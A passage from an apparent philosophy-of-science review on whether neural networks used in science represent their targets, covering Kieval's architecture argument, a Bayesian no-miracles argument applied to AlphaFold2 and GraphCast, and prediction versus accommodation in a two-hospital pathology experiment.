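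He argues that the two kinds are independent because researchers can reduce one without reducing the other. In one experiment, physicists trained networks to pick out collisions that had produced a hypothetical new particle. They then removed all information about one quantity, the particle's reconstructed mass, from the data. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer tell these collisions from ordinary ones, but for another it still partly could until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off. The physicists learned what the network relied on without studying how training had produced it. Other researchers have done the reverse, by measuring how much information each layer carried about the inputs and the correct outputs during training. They used arbitrary patterns of dots, so it did not matter what the data meant.

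What-opacity is the greater obstacle to representation because scientists need to know which quantities a network's parts track to use the network to reason about its target. The physicists could test for mass because they already had the concept. If a network relied on a property nobody had thought of, they would not know what to remove.

This account of opacity is in some tension with the claim about metaphor. If the network relied on mass before anyone found out, something in it already corresponded to mass without an interpreter. In a later paper, Boge calls such things functional concept proxies, meaning substructures that give a network some of the abilities that concepts give people, but that fail in ways a real concept would not. He can still reply that correspondence is not representation. Tree rings, for example, correspond to wet and dry years, but they are not a model of the climate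 until somebody uses them as one.

### Aboutness without intentions

The philosophers who proposed judging networks by accuracy rather than truth deny that representation needs an agent. They start from Ronald Giere's reasons for thinking that it does. Any two things are similar in some respects, so someone has to pick out the similarities that matter. Similarity also runs in both directions, whereas a portrait represents its sitter but not vice versa. Giere therefore appealed to the intentions of scientists.

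Defenders reply that aboutness solves both problems, whatever its source. If X is about Y, Y need not be about X, and X can be about one aspect of Y and not the rest. Intentions are one source of aboutness, and the causal, structural and functional theories of content describe others. If these theories succeed for brains, it is hard to see why they should fail for networks merely because no agent is involved. Defenders also argue that these contents help explain a network's success, since it would be mysterious that AlphaFold2 gets protein shapes right if nothing in it represented them.

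This reply blocks the inference from "no interpreter" to "no representation", but it does not show that a given network represents the target scientists care about. On the same theories, the attention weights of ESM-2 seemed to represent co-evolution rather than contact. The case is stronger for the two energy networks, because their training compared every output with a real energy. A functional theory therefore supports taking the outputs of both networks to be about energy, and the support is no stronger for the symmetric one. It is still an open question what the layers in between represent.

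The appeal to mystery is weaker because it assumes that success has to be explained by representation, which an instrumentalist would deny. One of the defenders has since expressed doubts about the wider argument in a talk called *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*. *Explaining AI's successes* argues instead for quasi-representations, which would be representations if they were also about their targets.

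### Duede's highly idealised model

Duede thinks it is easy to show that networks represent a target, because scientists take their inputs and outputs to stand for its states. The open question is how finely they represent it. A linear regression that predicts energy from the number of each kind of chemical bond is a fine-grained model, because each coefficient has a meaning, the amount that one more bond of that kind adds to the prediction. At the other extreme are highly idealised models such as the lattice gas automaton, which simulates a flowing fluid with a grid of points and a few rules for updating them in discrete time steps. It reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, but anyone who read it literally would draw false conclusions about what fluids are made of.

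Duede places networks at the idealised end. Nobody can tell by inspection what the hidden units and weights stand for, so a finer reading needs other evidence, and Duede finds none good enough.

Networks may represent their subject by building complex concepts out of simple ones, layer by layer. The developers of a network that predicts the energy of forming a compound from its elements reported that its first layer grouped elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential chemical knowledge. Duede replies that this reading assumes the layers have chemical contents, which is what needs to be shown. Each layer transforms the one before it, so at most it represents that layer. Similarly, a photograph of a painting of an orchard is a photograph of the painting, even if it preserves much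 information about the orchard.

This is too dismissive of the chemists' finding. The network received only the proportions of the elements in each compound, so the grouping must have come from training, which is some evidence that it corresponds to chemistry. But the finding does not show that the network uses the grouping, or that the grouping is about the elements. The photograph example also partly supports the opposite view, since someone who knows that the painting was accurate can learn about the orchard from the photograph.

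Duede also considers the idea that contents are spread across the whole network. If every unit helps to encode every content, a slight change to one weight alters the role of every unit, as does retraining the network. There is then no reason to expect any single unit to have a stable meaning. This strengthens the case against interpreting units and weights individually, but it is a weaker objection to interpreting directions in activation space, which might persist when individual units change.

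Duede's comparison with idealised models is not quite apt either. An idealisation misdescribes something, as a point on the lattice misdescribes the region of fluid it stands for. Nobody takes a weight in the generic energy network to stand for anything, so it doesn't misdescribe anything. Duede's definition of "highly idealised" covers any model with many parts that users cannot interpret, so it includes this network. The symmetric network is then slightly finer-grained than the generic one, since its distances stand for real distances. But for both networks, Duede firmly establishes only that the inputs and outputs represent, which an instrumentalist need not dispute.

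### Sullivan's toy models

Michael Tamir and Elay Shech argue that a network can fail to represent its target because its data are so unlike the target. Their example is a network that classifies photographs of moles and reportedly recognises melanoma better than dermatologists do. It requires images of 299 by 299 pixels, so its makers resized and distorted the originals. Sullivan replies in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that this argument assumes representation requires similarity. A photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted looks less like him than the original does, but a viewer who knows how to convert the colours back can draw the same conclusions about him from it.

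Sullivan takes this example from James Nguyen, who holds that a model represents its target when a suitable key translates facts about the model into true claims about the target. Nguyen developed the view for toy models, which are extremely simple and idealised. The economist Thomas Schelling, for example, placed two kinds of pieces on a checkerboard and moved any piece that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The board always ended up segregated. No real city is like this board, where moving costs nothing and there is no institutional racism. But the key translates the inevitable segregation on the board into the weaker claim that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have even a mild preference about the race of their neighbours.

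Sullivan argues that trained networks work in a similar way, using a two-part key. An interpretability method first translates the network's weights into features that people can understand, such as differences in pigmentation. A second translation connects these features to the target, yielding the claim that such differences may indicate melanoma. Individual weights need not represent anything, as long as higher-level facts about the network can be translated.

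For the generic energy network, the first step might show that the output depends mainly on the distances between neighbouring atoms. In the second step, chemists would infer that stretching a bond may change a molecule's energy. The key for the symmetric network would be shorter because its inputs are already distances. But Sullivan's view gives no reason to say that only one of the two networks represents molecules.

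Schelling wrote the rule for moving pieces on his board himself, so he knew which process to look for in real cities. Nobody writes the rules that a network learns, and they are hard to recover from it, which weakens the comparison between the two. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart raised this objection to an earlier paper of Sullivan's that used the same example, as Buijsman and Durán (2024) report in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. Sullivan grants that the right key for a network may be unknown, but regards this as a separate problem from lack of similarity.

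It is separate, but still a problem for the claim that networks represent. Nobody can read Linear A, a script of ancient Crete, but its tablets represent something because the people who wrote them had a key. If neither a network's authors nor its users have a key, Nguyen's view implies at most that the network could come to represent its target. Sullivan could add that a network's contents come from training rather than from a user, but that argument would rely on the theories of content from the last section instead.

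Sullivan also has a fallback for readers who insist that representation requires similarity. Even if networks do not represent, they might help people to understand the world, as false assumptions in science often do. Whether they do depends on whether their idealisations fail, and Sullivan leaves open what counts as failure. For example, Sullivan says that the simplest networks treat their inputs as causally independent, which is harmless for some targets and badly wrong for others. The fallback is of little use to a realist about the target, because a network can suggest a good hypothesis without being accurate about anything.

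### Kieval on architecture

Kieval agrees with Sullivan that representation depends on what a model's users do. Modellers who work with toy models divide the model into parts and treat the parts as standing for features of the target. Kieval observes that people who build and apply generic networks seldom do this, and instead train the network, test it and accept its predictions. On a substantive account of representation, the relation between model and target depends on users interpreting the model's parts in this way, so Kieval concludes that generic networks do not represent their targets.

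Kieval thinks interpretability methods do not fill the gap. They explain the network, as Oh and Jin also stress, but need not give scientists a representation of the target to reason with.

Neuroscience is an exception that supports Kieval's point. Buijsman and Durán note that neuroscientists can take artificial neurons to stand for real ones and weights for the strength of the connections between them. A chemist who used the same program to predict energies would have no such interpretation, even though the numbers would be the same and only the practice around them would differ.

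Khalifa, Millson and Risjord's deflationary account also demands a lot of a model's users, although deflationary accounts look easier to satisfy. The conclusion must follow from the model (derivation). Users must interpret the model's parts in light of what they know about the target (characterisation), and they must be able to use the interpreted model to answer their question (relevance). They also need justified measurements, and no known facts may undermine the conclusion. Kieval grants that generic networks can meet the derivation, relevance and measurement conditions, but not the characterisation condition.

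A deflationist could drop that condition. Kieval suggests that Suárez, whose account is more minimal, might count any practice of using one thing to draw conclusions about another as representation. The generic energy network would then represent molecules, but a great many other things would also count as representations, including every thermometer that someone reads. Kieval finds both options unsatisfying, because keeping the condition excludes a wide class of successful scientific tools and dropping it threatens to make representation trivial.

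Kieval addresses this problem by looking at how engineers choose a network's architecture, the arrangement of its components. A large enough network can approximate almost any continuous function, including ones that overfit its training data, so engineers build in assumptions that favour some functions over others. Sometimes they take these assumptions from a theory of the target. Kieval's example is AlphaFold2, whose designers drew on the triangle inequality. The distances between residues in any protein must satisfy this rule. If residue A is 4 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A cannot be more than 9 from C.

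Kieval calls such choices indirect characterisation. The engineers use their knowledge of the target to limit what the network can learn, without saying what the parts of the trained network mean. If the limits fit the target, scientists have some reason to believe that the learned parts track real structure in it, even if nobody can say which part tracks what. This reason is provisional and depends on local facts about the target, but Kieval thinks it is enough to support the bare form of surrogative inference on a deflationary account.

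On Kieval's account, the symmetric energy network represents molecules and the generic one only predicts their energies, whereas the other views treated the two almost alike. The chemists know why the symmetric network should give a molecule the same energy after it is rotated, and their reason covers every molecule and angle, including those they never test. For the generic network, they have only a record of correct answers.

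A built-in symmetry gives scientists a reason to trust a network's predictions for rotated molecules that its past accuracy alone does not. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaced part of a climate model and became inaccurate when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer than in its training data. Suzanne Kawamleh blames this on the network's failure to represent the physical processes. That diagnosis goes further than the evidence, since a simple regression whose coefficients all have physical meanings can also fail outside the range of its data. But the example shows why scientists want a reason to trust a network beyond its past accuracy.

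It is less clear that this difference should determine which networks represent their subject. Kieval describes the justification as stronger for one kind of network and weaker for the other, which suggests a scale, but also says that networks represent only when their design encodes theoretical knowledge. Suppose that training led the generic network to compute the distances between atoms internally and to treat them exactly as the symmetric network does. The two networks would then use the same structure, yet by Kieval's condition only the symmetric one would represent molecules, because of what its designers had in mind. A realist about the target should reject this result, because whether a structure matches the world does not depend on anyone's reasons for expecting it to. A deflationist can accept it, just as we might deny that a lucky guesser knows the answer.

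Indirect characterisation also gives the best support to the symmetry, which interests a realist least because it came from the designers and not from training, like the built-in assumptions of a convolutional network. The designers did not know how energy depends on the distances, so the network had to learn this from the data. The symmetry rules out many wrong answers, but it still allows countless functions of the distances, and it does not show that the network found its function by matching anything in the molecule beyond its energy.

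## The no-miracles argument applied to AI systems

If the realist's inference from success to approximate truth also works for networks, a scientist could conclude that a successful network contains something accurate without knowing which part is accurate.

Hilary Putnam gave the inference its best-known form in 1975, when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of satellite navigation. Engineers rely on relativity to make it work, and this is supposed to be a good reason to think relativity is approximately true.

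Putnam was writing about science in general, but philosophers have often applied the argument to one theory at a time, and in that form it has a logical flaw.

### The base-rate fallacy

Colin Howson objected in 2000 that the argument about a single theory commits the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how common something is when interpreting a test for it. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, illustrates the fallacy with a disease that one person in a thousand has. A test always detects the disease, but it also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. If doctors test a thousand people at random, about one person with the disease and about 50 healthy people will test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 2 percent chance of having the disease. When psychologists ask people this kind of question, the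 most common answer is 95 percent. Dyck (2023) explains in *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* that this answer would be right only if half the population had the disease.

In Howson's comparison, predictive success is the positive test and approximate truth is the disease. Let T mean that a theory is approximately true and S that it is predictively successful, and write P(S | T) for the probability of S given T. The realist assumes that P(S | T) is high and P(S | not T) is low, and concludes that P(T | S) is high. But Bayes' theorem gives

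P(T | S) = P(S | T)P(T) / [P(S | T)P(T) + P(S | not T)P(not T)],

which also depends on P(T), the probability that the theory is approximately true before anyone tests it. Suppose that P(S | T) is 0.9 and P(S | not T) is 0.1. Then P(T | S) is 0.9 if P(T) is 0.5, but only about 0.08 if P(T) is 0.01. The realist's premises do not settle the value of P(T), and the realist cannot just assume that it is reasonably high, because antirealists deny exactly that.

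*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) rejects Howson's charge, arguing that people commit the fallacy only when they have access to the base rate, which nobody has for scientific theories. This may clear realists of the fallacy, but they still can't conclude that P(T | S) is high without some idea of the base rate.

Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the charge treats theories as random draws. On Henderson's view, the success of science is evidence that scientists' methods favour approximately true theories. Nyström agrees with critics who say this bias does not determine P(T). If one candidate theory in a thousand is approximately true, and scientists are ten times as likely to select a true candidate as a false one, only about 1 percent of the theories they select will be true.

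### The success rate of a field

Nyström defends a different repair, which Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed. They return to Putnam's general claim and ask how often theories in a whole research field succeed. Let R be the statement that a certain fraction of the field's tested theories have succeeded. They treat a new theory as a random pick from the field, so its chance of success, P(S | R), equals that fraction.

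Successful theories are either approximately true or not. If "high" stands for the chance that a true theory succeeds and "low" for the chance that an untrue one does, then

P(S | R) = high × P(T | R) + low × (1 − P(T | R)).

Solving this for P(T | R) gives

P(T | R) = (P(S | R) − low) / (high − low).

The two premises and the field's success rate determine the prior probability that a theory is approximately true, so the realist no longer has to assume a value for it. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the theory is approximately true given that it has succeeded.

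Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, who later applied the argument to AI, give an example in which 90% of approximately true theories succeed, 10% of other theories succeed, and 30% of all theories succeed. The prior probability that a theory is approximately true is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. Of a thousand theories, 250 are approximately true, and 225 of those succeed. Of the other 750, 75 succeed. The probability that a successful theory is approximately true is therefore 225/300 = 0.75, so a field in which most theories fail can still support realism about the ones that succeed.

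The result is sensitive to both the success rate and the value of low:

| Success rate | Low | Prior probability of truth | Probability of truth after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.375 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Halving the success rate halves the final probability. Raising low from 0.1 to 0.25 does more damage, even though success still looks unlikely for an untrue theory. The reason is clearer if we combine the two steps into one formula:

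P(T | S and R) = [high / (high − low)] × (1 − low / P(S | R)).

For a successful theory to be more likely true than not, the overall success rate of theories has to be well above the rate at which untrue theories succeed. If true theories succeed with probability 0.9 and untrue ones with probability 0.1, the overall success rate must exceed 0.18.

Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, doubts that we can learn much about a new theory from a field's past successes. Nyström recounts Boge's example of weather forecasters in ancient Greece. Even if several of them have done fairly well, an unknown newcomer may not, because the newcomer may use quite different methods. Similarly, the successes of Newton's mechanics and special relativity gave physicists no obvious reason to trust general relativity where it conflicted with Newton's mechanics, and several rival theories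 of gravity failed.

Nyström replies that this is how statistical estimates normally work. If we know only that a theory belongs to a field, our best estimate of its chance of success is our estimate of the field's success rate, which rises with each new success and falls with each failure. Someone who knows that the new theory differs from the old ones in a relevant way should use that knowledge, but has to say what the difference is. This seems right about theories. A critic of the AI version would likewise need to find a way in which successful networks differ from each other that affects whether they succeed.

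Boge's other objection concerns fields whose successful theories contradict one another. For instance, some models of the atomic nucleus assume that the particles inside it interact strongly, while others assume that they hardly interact. Suppose a field's theories divide equally into ten groups that cannot be true together. At most a tenth of the theories are then approximately true. If true theories succeed at a rate of 0.9 and untrue ones at a rate of 0.1, the overall success rate cannot exceed 0.18. If the actual rate is 0.3, at least one of these assumptions is false. Nyström answers that we should reject the premise that untrue theories rarely succeed, since in such a field they evidently succeed quite often.

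That answer keeps the argument valid, but it relies on the premise that a false theory is unlikely to succeed. Dawid and Hartmann claim only that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that this premise is true. Laudan's examples of successful but false theories, such as the ether theory, are evidence that it may not be.

### From theories to AI systems

In 2024 Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel argued that the same reasoning applies to AI systems. They are the philosophers who proposed judging networks by accuracy instead of truth and who denied that representation needs an agent. Let A be any AI system that scientists use for prediction, and let F be the rate at which such systems succeed. Their argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

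1. Given F, A is likely to be successful if it accurately represents the targets of its task.
2. Given F, A is unlikely to be successful if it does not accurately represent them.
3. Therefore, given F, A probably does accurately represent them if it is successful.

The argument has the same form as Dawid and Hartmann's, with "accurately represents its targets" in place of "is approximately true". The calculation is also the same. If models that accurately represent their targets succeeded with probability 0.9 and other models with probability 0.1, an overall success rate of 0.3 would again imply a probability of 0.75 that a successful model accurately represents its targets.

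One apparent difference is that a network contains no identifiable theory. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that scientists don't make predictions from isolated theories either. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used disturbances in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unseen planet. He relied on Newton's law of gravitation, observations, estimates of the planets' masses, a model that treated planets as points, and mathematical approximations. He also used the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the sizes of planets' orbits, to guess that the new planet's orbit would be about twice as wide as Uranus's. Astronomers found Neptune close to where he predicted, although the Titius–Bode law is far from true. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that a prediction's success is evidence for the overall accuracy of everything that went into it, and that a network's success can likewise be evidence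 for its overall accuracy.

The example is a good reply to the demand for a theory, but it weakens the conclusion. If an inaccurate part can contribute to a famous success, the success of the whole is little evidence that any particular part is accurate. Finding out whether a particular feature or attention head matches something in the world requires other evidence.

Rowbottom and colleagues claim only that their argument is as good as the standard one, so that we should accept both or reject both. A realist who accepts the standard argument should therefore accept that successful AI systems represent their targets accurately. But anyone who is confident that a network can predict well while representing nothing accurately could side with the antirealist and conclude that success is a poor guide to the truth of theories too.

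The no-miracles arguments for theories and for networks have the same form, but they might differ in strength, because an inaccurate network may be more likely to succeed than an inaccurate theory. A physicist's theory usually consists of a few equations that must also fit with the rest of physics. A network may have millions of adjustable parameters, and its training usually rewards only correct outputs, so it has more ways to predict well without accurate representations. Suppose the chance that an inaccurate candidate succeeds were 0.1 for theories and 0.25 for networks, and the overall success rate were 0.3 for both. A successful theory would then probably be true, while a successful network would probably be inaccurate, and realists could consistently accept the argument for theories and reject it for networks.

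Critics also dispute what counts as a network's success. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue that how training selects a network already explains most of that success.

### AlphaFold2

The main example in the 2024 argument is the protein structure predictor AlphaFold2. It entered CASP14, the 2020 round of a competition in which organisers compare predicted protein shapes with experimental results. Its median error for the backbone, the chain of atoms running the length of the protein, was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entrant had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

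AlphaFold2 works in two stages. The first, the Evoformer, takes the protein's sequence, related sequences from other organisms, and templates from proteins of known shape, and produces two arrays of numbers. The "single representation" has an entry for each residue and carries information about how that residue relates to those in similar proteins. The "pair representation" has an entry for every pair of residues (10,000 entries for a protein with 100 residues) and carries information about how the residues are likely to be arranged in space. The second stage, the structure module, turns these arrays into positions for the atoms and improves them over several rounds.

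Rowbottom and colleagues think both premises are plausible for AlphaFold2. Its success would be unsurprising if it had learned accurate hypotheses about how a protein's sequence relates to its shape, and much less likely if it systematically misrepresented proteins, for example by violating the geometric rules that all real distances obey.

This comparison gives the second premise too little support, because the premise covers every system that fails to represent its target accurately, not only those with badly mistaken representations. The imaginary tide predictor that copies an earlier water level forecasts well without representing the moon at all. To show that success without accurate representation is unlikely, a realist would have to show that such networks are rare among successful ones.

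How rare they are depends on what the "targets" of a task include. If AlphaFold2's only target is the final positions of the atoms, low is close to zero, but the conclusion is only about the network's whole function, and an instrumentalist can accept it. If the targets also include whatever makes a protein take the shape it does, the conclusion is much more interesting, and low might be large. Rowbottom and colleagues consider it fairly uncontroversial that AlphaFold2 represents the positions of atoms. They think it probably also uses many statistical laws about how parts of a protein fit together, but concede that its opacity makes these hard to identify.

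The pair representation is a better candidate than either of these because it lies inside the network but has a fairly clear subject. AlphaFold2's designers included a loss term that rewarded the network when the distances between residues could be read off the pair representation. By the functional theory of content, that is a good reason to say the pair representation is about distances, but the reason comes from how the designers trained the network. A scientist who knows about the loss term can reach this conclusion without the no-miracles argument, and one who doesn't could not get from AlphaFold2's success to a claim about this part in particular.

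Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs replaced AlphaFold2 in 2024 with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. AlphaFold 3 has a simpler first stage, and a second stage that starts from random atomic positions and gradually removes the noise, but it still has a pair representation. A realist might compare this to the reappearance of Fresnel's equations in Maxwell's theory, since the part that seemed responsible for success has survived. The comparison is only partly apt, because engineers chose to keep the pair representation and AlphaFold 3 learned its own parameters for filling it in. Only the design is certain to have survived, not anything AlphaFold2 learned.

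### Quasi-representations

Two of the three philosophers, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, have since weakened the argument's conclusion. In *Explaining AI’s successes*, they argue that predictive success is evidence for hidden quasi-representations, which would count as representations if they were also about something. Their argument therefore avoids the dispute over whether a network can be about its target without a user who interprets it. Boge and Kieval could deny that a network represents anything and still accept that it contains quasi-representations.

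Any system that accurately represents its target also has an accurate quasi-representation, so the new conclusion is at least as probable as the old one and may be much more probable. Take a thousand systems with the proportions of the published example. Of these, 250 accurately represent their targets, of which 225 succeed, and 750 do not, of which 75 succeed. Suppose that 50 of the 750 have exactly the right internal structure, but nothing makes this structure about the target, and that 45 of these 50 succeed. Those 45 count as successes without accurate representation in the old argument, but as successes with accurate quasi-representation in the new one. So 300 systems have accurate quasi-representations, of which 270 succeed, and 700 do not, of which 30 succeed. The probability that a successful system has the property the argument attributes to it rises from 0.75 to 0.9, and the success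 rate among systems without that property falls from 0.1 to about 0.04.

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel illustrate the idea with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind network that forecasts global weather. In 2023 it outperformed the best operational forecasting system on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026), and it produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI system in regular service since February 2025.

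GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart and predicts its state six hours later. It then uses this prediction as an input to the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Within each step, it passes information between points on a mesh that covers the globe. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activations on this mesh that moved at a storm's speed and grew stronger when the storm did, and that disabling the pattern made forecasts of the storm fail. The pattern would be related to the storm much as a representation of it would be, so it would count as a quasi-representation whether or not it was about the storm.

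The weaker notion is useful here because it is unclear what such a pattern would be about. GraphCast learned from reanalysis data, reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with the output of a physics-based model. A pattern that matched the storms in these data might be about real storms or about storms as the physics-based model depicts them. The original argument requires a choice between these because it concludes that the system represents its target, but the newer argument does not require one.

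Quasi-representations could be very rich or very thin. *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that AI weather models are solving physical equations. If they are, a realist would have a strong case that part of the network's calculation matches how the atmosphere behaves. But GraphCast might instead contain a large collection of statistical regularities, such as a tendency for low pressure over Iceland to precede strong winds in Norway. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel say their argument is compatible with both selective realism, which is realism about only some parts of a theory, and antirealism, because one can understand quasi-representations thinly. This makes the argument easier to accept, since people can accept it without being realists.

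They defend the argument against the charges that quasi-representation is underspecified and that the claim is trivial. These charges are in tension, as one attempt to make the notion more precise shows. Pizzochero and Ratti take quasi-representations to be close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns. In Dennett's example, someone has to transmit an image of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if the image shows five evenly spaced bars, describing the bars may take fewer. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of this kind is more efficient than the full list. On this reading, a network has a quasi-representation when it has captured a regularity that makes the data compressible.

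This definition is clear enough to answer the charge of vagueness, but it makes the charge of triviality more serious. A network that reliably predicts new cases must have captured some regularity, so its success almost guarantees that it has a quasi-representation in this sense. The copying tide predictor has one, since the water level tends to repeat after 24 hours and 50 minutes. A defender can reply that the claim still rules out luck and systems that have merely stored their training examples. The claim is therefore true and has some content, but few instrumentalists would object to it.

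A defender could avoid triviality by requiring more of a quasi-representation, for example that separate parts of the network match separate parts of the target and that the network uses the relations between them. The copying tide predictor would then not qualify, since no part of it matches the moon or the sun. But it would still predict well, so the defender would again need evidence that such cases are rare. Dropping aboutness removes one objection to the original argument but doesn't make that evidence easier to find.

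### Which systems to count

Both AI arguments rely on the success rate of AI systems, which nobody has measured. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender think that even for ordinary theories, it is impossible to count, or even fairly sample, all the ones that scientists considered in mature fields. Nyström replies that an exact figure is unnecessary, because a rough range may be enough to show that the final probability is above one half. For AI systems, that probability could easily be above or below one half, depending on what one counts.

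It is not obvious what counts as a single system. A team may train 200 versions of a network, with different settings and random starting values, and publish the best one. The success rate is then one out of one if we count published systems, but perhaps one out of 200 if we count every version the team trained. The rate also depends on how we define the field. AlphaFold2 is a protein structure predictor, a neural network in biology and a predictive AI system in science, and these classes may have very different success rates.

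A system's success also depends on the test. GraphCast did very well on the 1,380 measures, but Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* reports on a study in which a leading physics-based model did better than GraphCast and other AI models on record-breaking events. The researchers looked for heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020 that broke the records set between 1979 and 2017. For 2020 alone, they found about 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records. Someone estimating the success rate has to decide whether to count GraphCast as one success, one partial failure, or many results of both kinds.

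Unreported failures make published success rates too high. Suppose researchers have published 200 systems, of which 180 succeeded, a rate of 0.9. If high is 0.9 and low is 0.1, the formula implies that all 200 systems are accurate, which nobody should believe. Now suppose researchers also trained 400 systems that failed and never reported them. The true rate is then 180 out of 600, or 0.3, and the probability that a successful system is accurate falls to 0.75. With another 600 unreported failures, the rate would be 0.15 and the probability 0.375.

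But this calculation keeps low at 0.1 throughout, which may be a mistake. In the group of 600, 150 systems are accurate and 135 of them succeed, while 450 are inaccurate and 45 of them succeed. If the 600 further failures were all inaccurate systems, then 45 out of 1,050 inaccurate systems succeeded, so low falls to about 0.04. The probability then returns to 0.75, because finding more failures does not change how many of the 180 successful systems are accurate. Dawid and Hartmann make the same point about theories, noting that unpromising theories reduce both the overall success rate and the rate at which untrue theories succeed.

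Unreported failures weaken the no-miracles argument most when we have an independent reason to believe that an inaccurate network would have a low chance of success. Dawid and Hartmann give the example of a lottery with a million possible numbers, in which a ticket has won and somebody suspects fraud. If all million tickets were sold, one of them had to win, so the win is no evidence of fraud. If only ten were sold, a fair draw had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a winner, so the win is strong evidence of fraud. Similarly, if we knew that an inaccurate network had a one in a thousand chance of passing a test by luck, we would still need to know whether its makers had tried ten networks or ten thousand.

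For most networks, we don't know how often those with inaccurate internal structures succeed. To estimate this rate directly, researchers would have to identify the inaccurate networks and count how many succeed. They would have to identify them by studying their internals, because using success to sort them would assume what the argument is trying to prove.

CASP partly solves the counting problem. Its organisers score all the entries on the same proteins, so the failures are recorded along with the successes, and each new round adds more data. This gives a more reliable estimate of the success rate than a survey of published papers would. The estimate still leaves out the versions that each team tried and discarded before entering.

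## Whether correct answers on unseen data are the right kind of success

Realists who use the no-miracles argument do not count every success as evidence. If a scientist adjusts a theory until it fits a set of measurements, the fit is no miracle. Realists therefore put most weight on novel predictions, which are correct claims about things the scientist did not use to build the theory. Machine learning researchers similarly test a network on examples they kept out of its training. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that this safeguard is weaker than it looks, and that most correct answers on unseen examples are not predictions in the sense realists need.

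### Prediction and accommodation

Pizzochero and Ratti start from the philosopher Roger White's 2003 definitions of accommodation and prediction. A theory that entails a fact accommodates the fact if someone constructed the theory to entail it, and predicts the fact otherwise. The difference depends on how the theory came about, not when people learned the fact. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) gives the example of the slow shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew about the shift long before general relativity, but Einstein seemingly did not use it to build the theory, so by White's definition the theory predicted it.

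The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes White's comparison of a theorist to an archer. An arrow in the bullseye shows skill only if nobody painted the target around it afterwards. Similarly, a theory's fit with the data is evidence that the theorist's methods aim reliably at the truth, unless the theorist designed the theory to fit.

In machine learning, "prediction" means any output, even for an image from the training set. Pizzochero and Ratti therefore adapt White's definitions. A network's correct answer to an input is an accommodation if training selected the network to give that answer to that input, and otherwise it is a prediction. White describes theorising as taking a theory off a library shelf, and training similarly selects one of the vast number of parameter settings that a network's design allows.

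Pizzochero and Ratti deny that a correct answer about an unseen image is a prediction, although it looks like one on these definitions. They think training selects a network for the patterns in its examples, not for the individual examples. Suppose a student finds that a spring stretches 2 centimetres under 1 kilogram, 4 under 2 and 8 under 4, and draws a straight line through the points. The line correctly gives 6 centimetres for 3 kilograms, a weight the student never tried. By Pizzochero and Ratti's criterion, this answer is an accommodation, because the student chose the line for a pattern that the new case shares with the old ones.

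They define a pattern using the compression test that Dennett proposed in *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett printed the image of black bars several times with different amounts of random noise. When there are only a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is still shorter than listing every dot. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until describing the bars saves nothing. A pattern is real if the shorter description exists, even if nobody can find it, and creatures with different senses might notice patterns that people miss.

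This test suits networks, which may pick up regularities that no expert has noticed. But it doesn't distinguish patterns by their source. The way a laboratory prepares its samples can make images compressible, just as a disease can.

### Two hospitals

Pizzochero and Ratti illustrate this with an experiment on breast cancer. They trained ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, to recognise metastases (cancer that has spread) in small image patches of lymph-node tissue. The patches came from twenty slides, ten from each of two Dutch hospitals that had prepared and stained them differently. Pathologists had marked the metastases on the slides.

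Pizzochero and Ratti trained the network on patches from eight slides at the first hospital, then tested it on the other two slides and on all 34,904 patches from the second hospital. They repeated the procedure five times with different random starting points. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen metastatic patch than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average AUC was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

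A new patch from the first hospital contains patterns from the disease and from the hospital's way of preparing slides. Training selected the network for fitting both, so Pizzochero and Ratti call a correct answer a pure accommodation. A patch from the second hospital shares the disease patterns but has different preparation patterns, so a correct answer is partly accommodation and partly prediction. A pure prediction would require an input that shares no patterns with the training data, and the network could then be correct only by luck.

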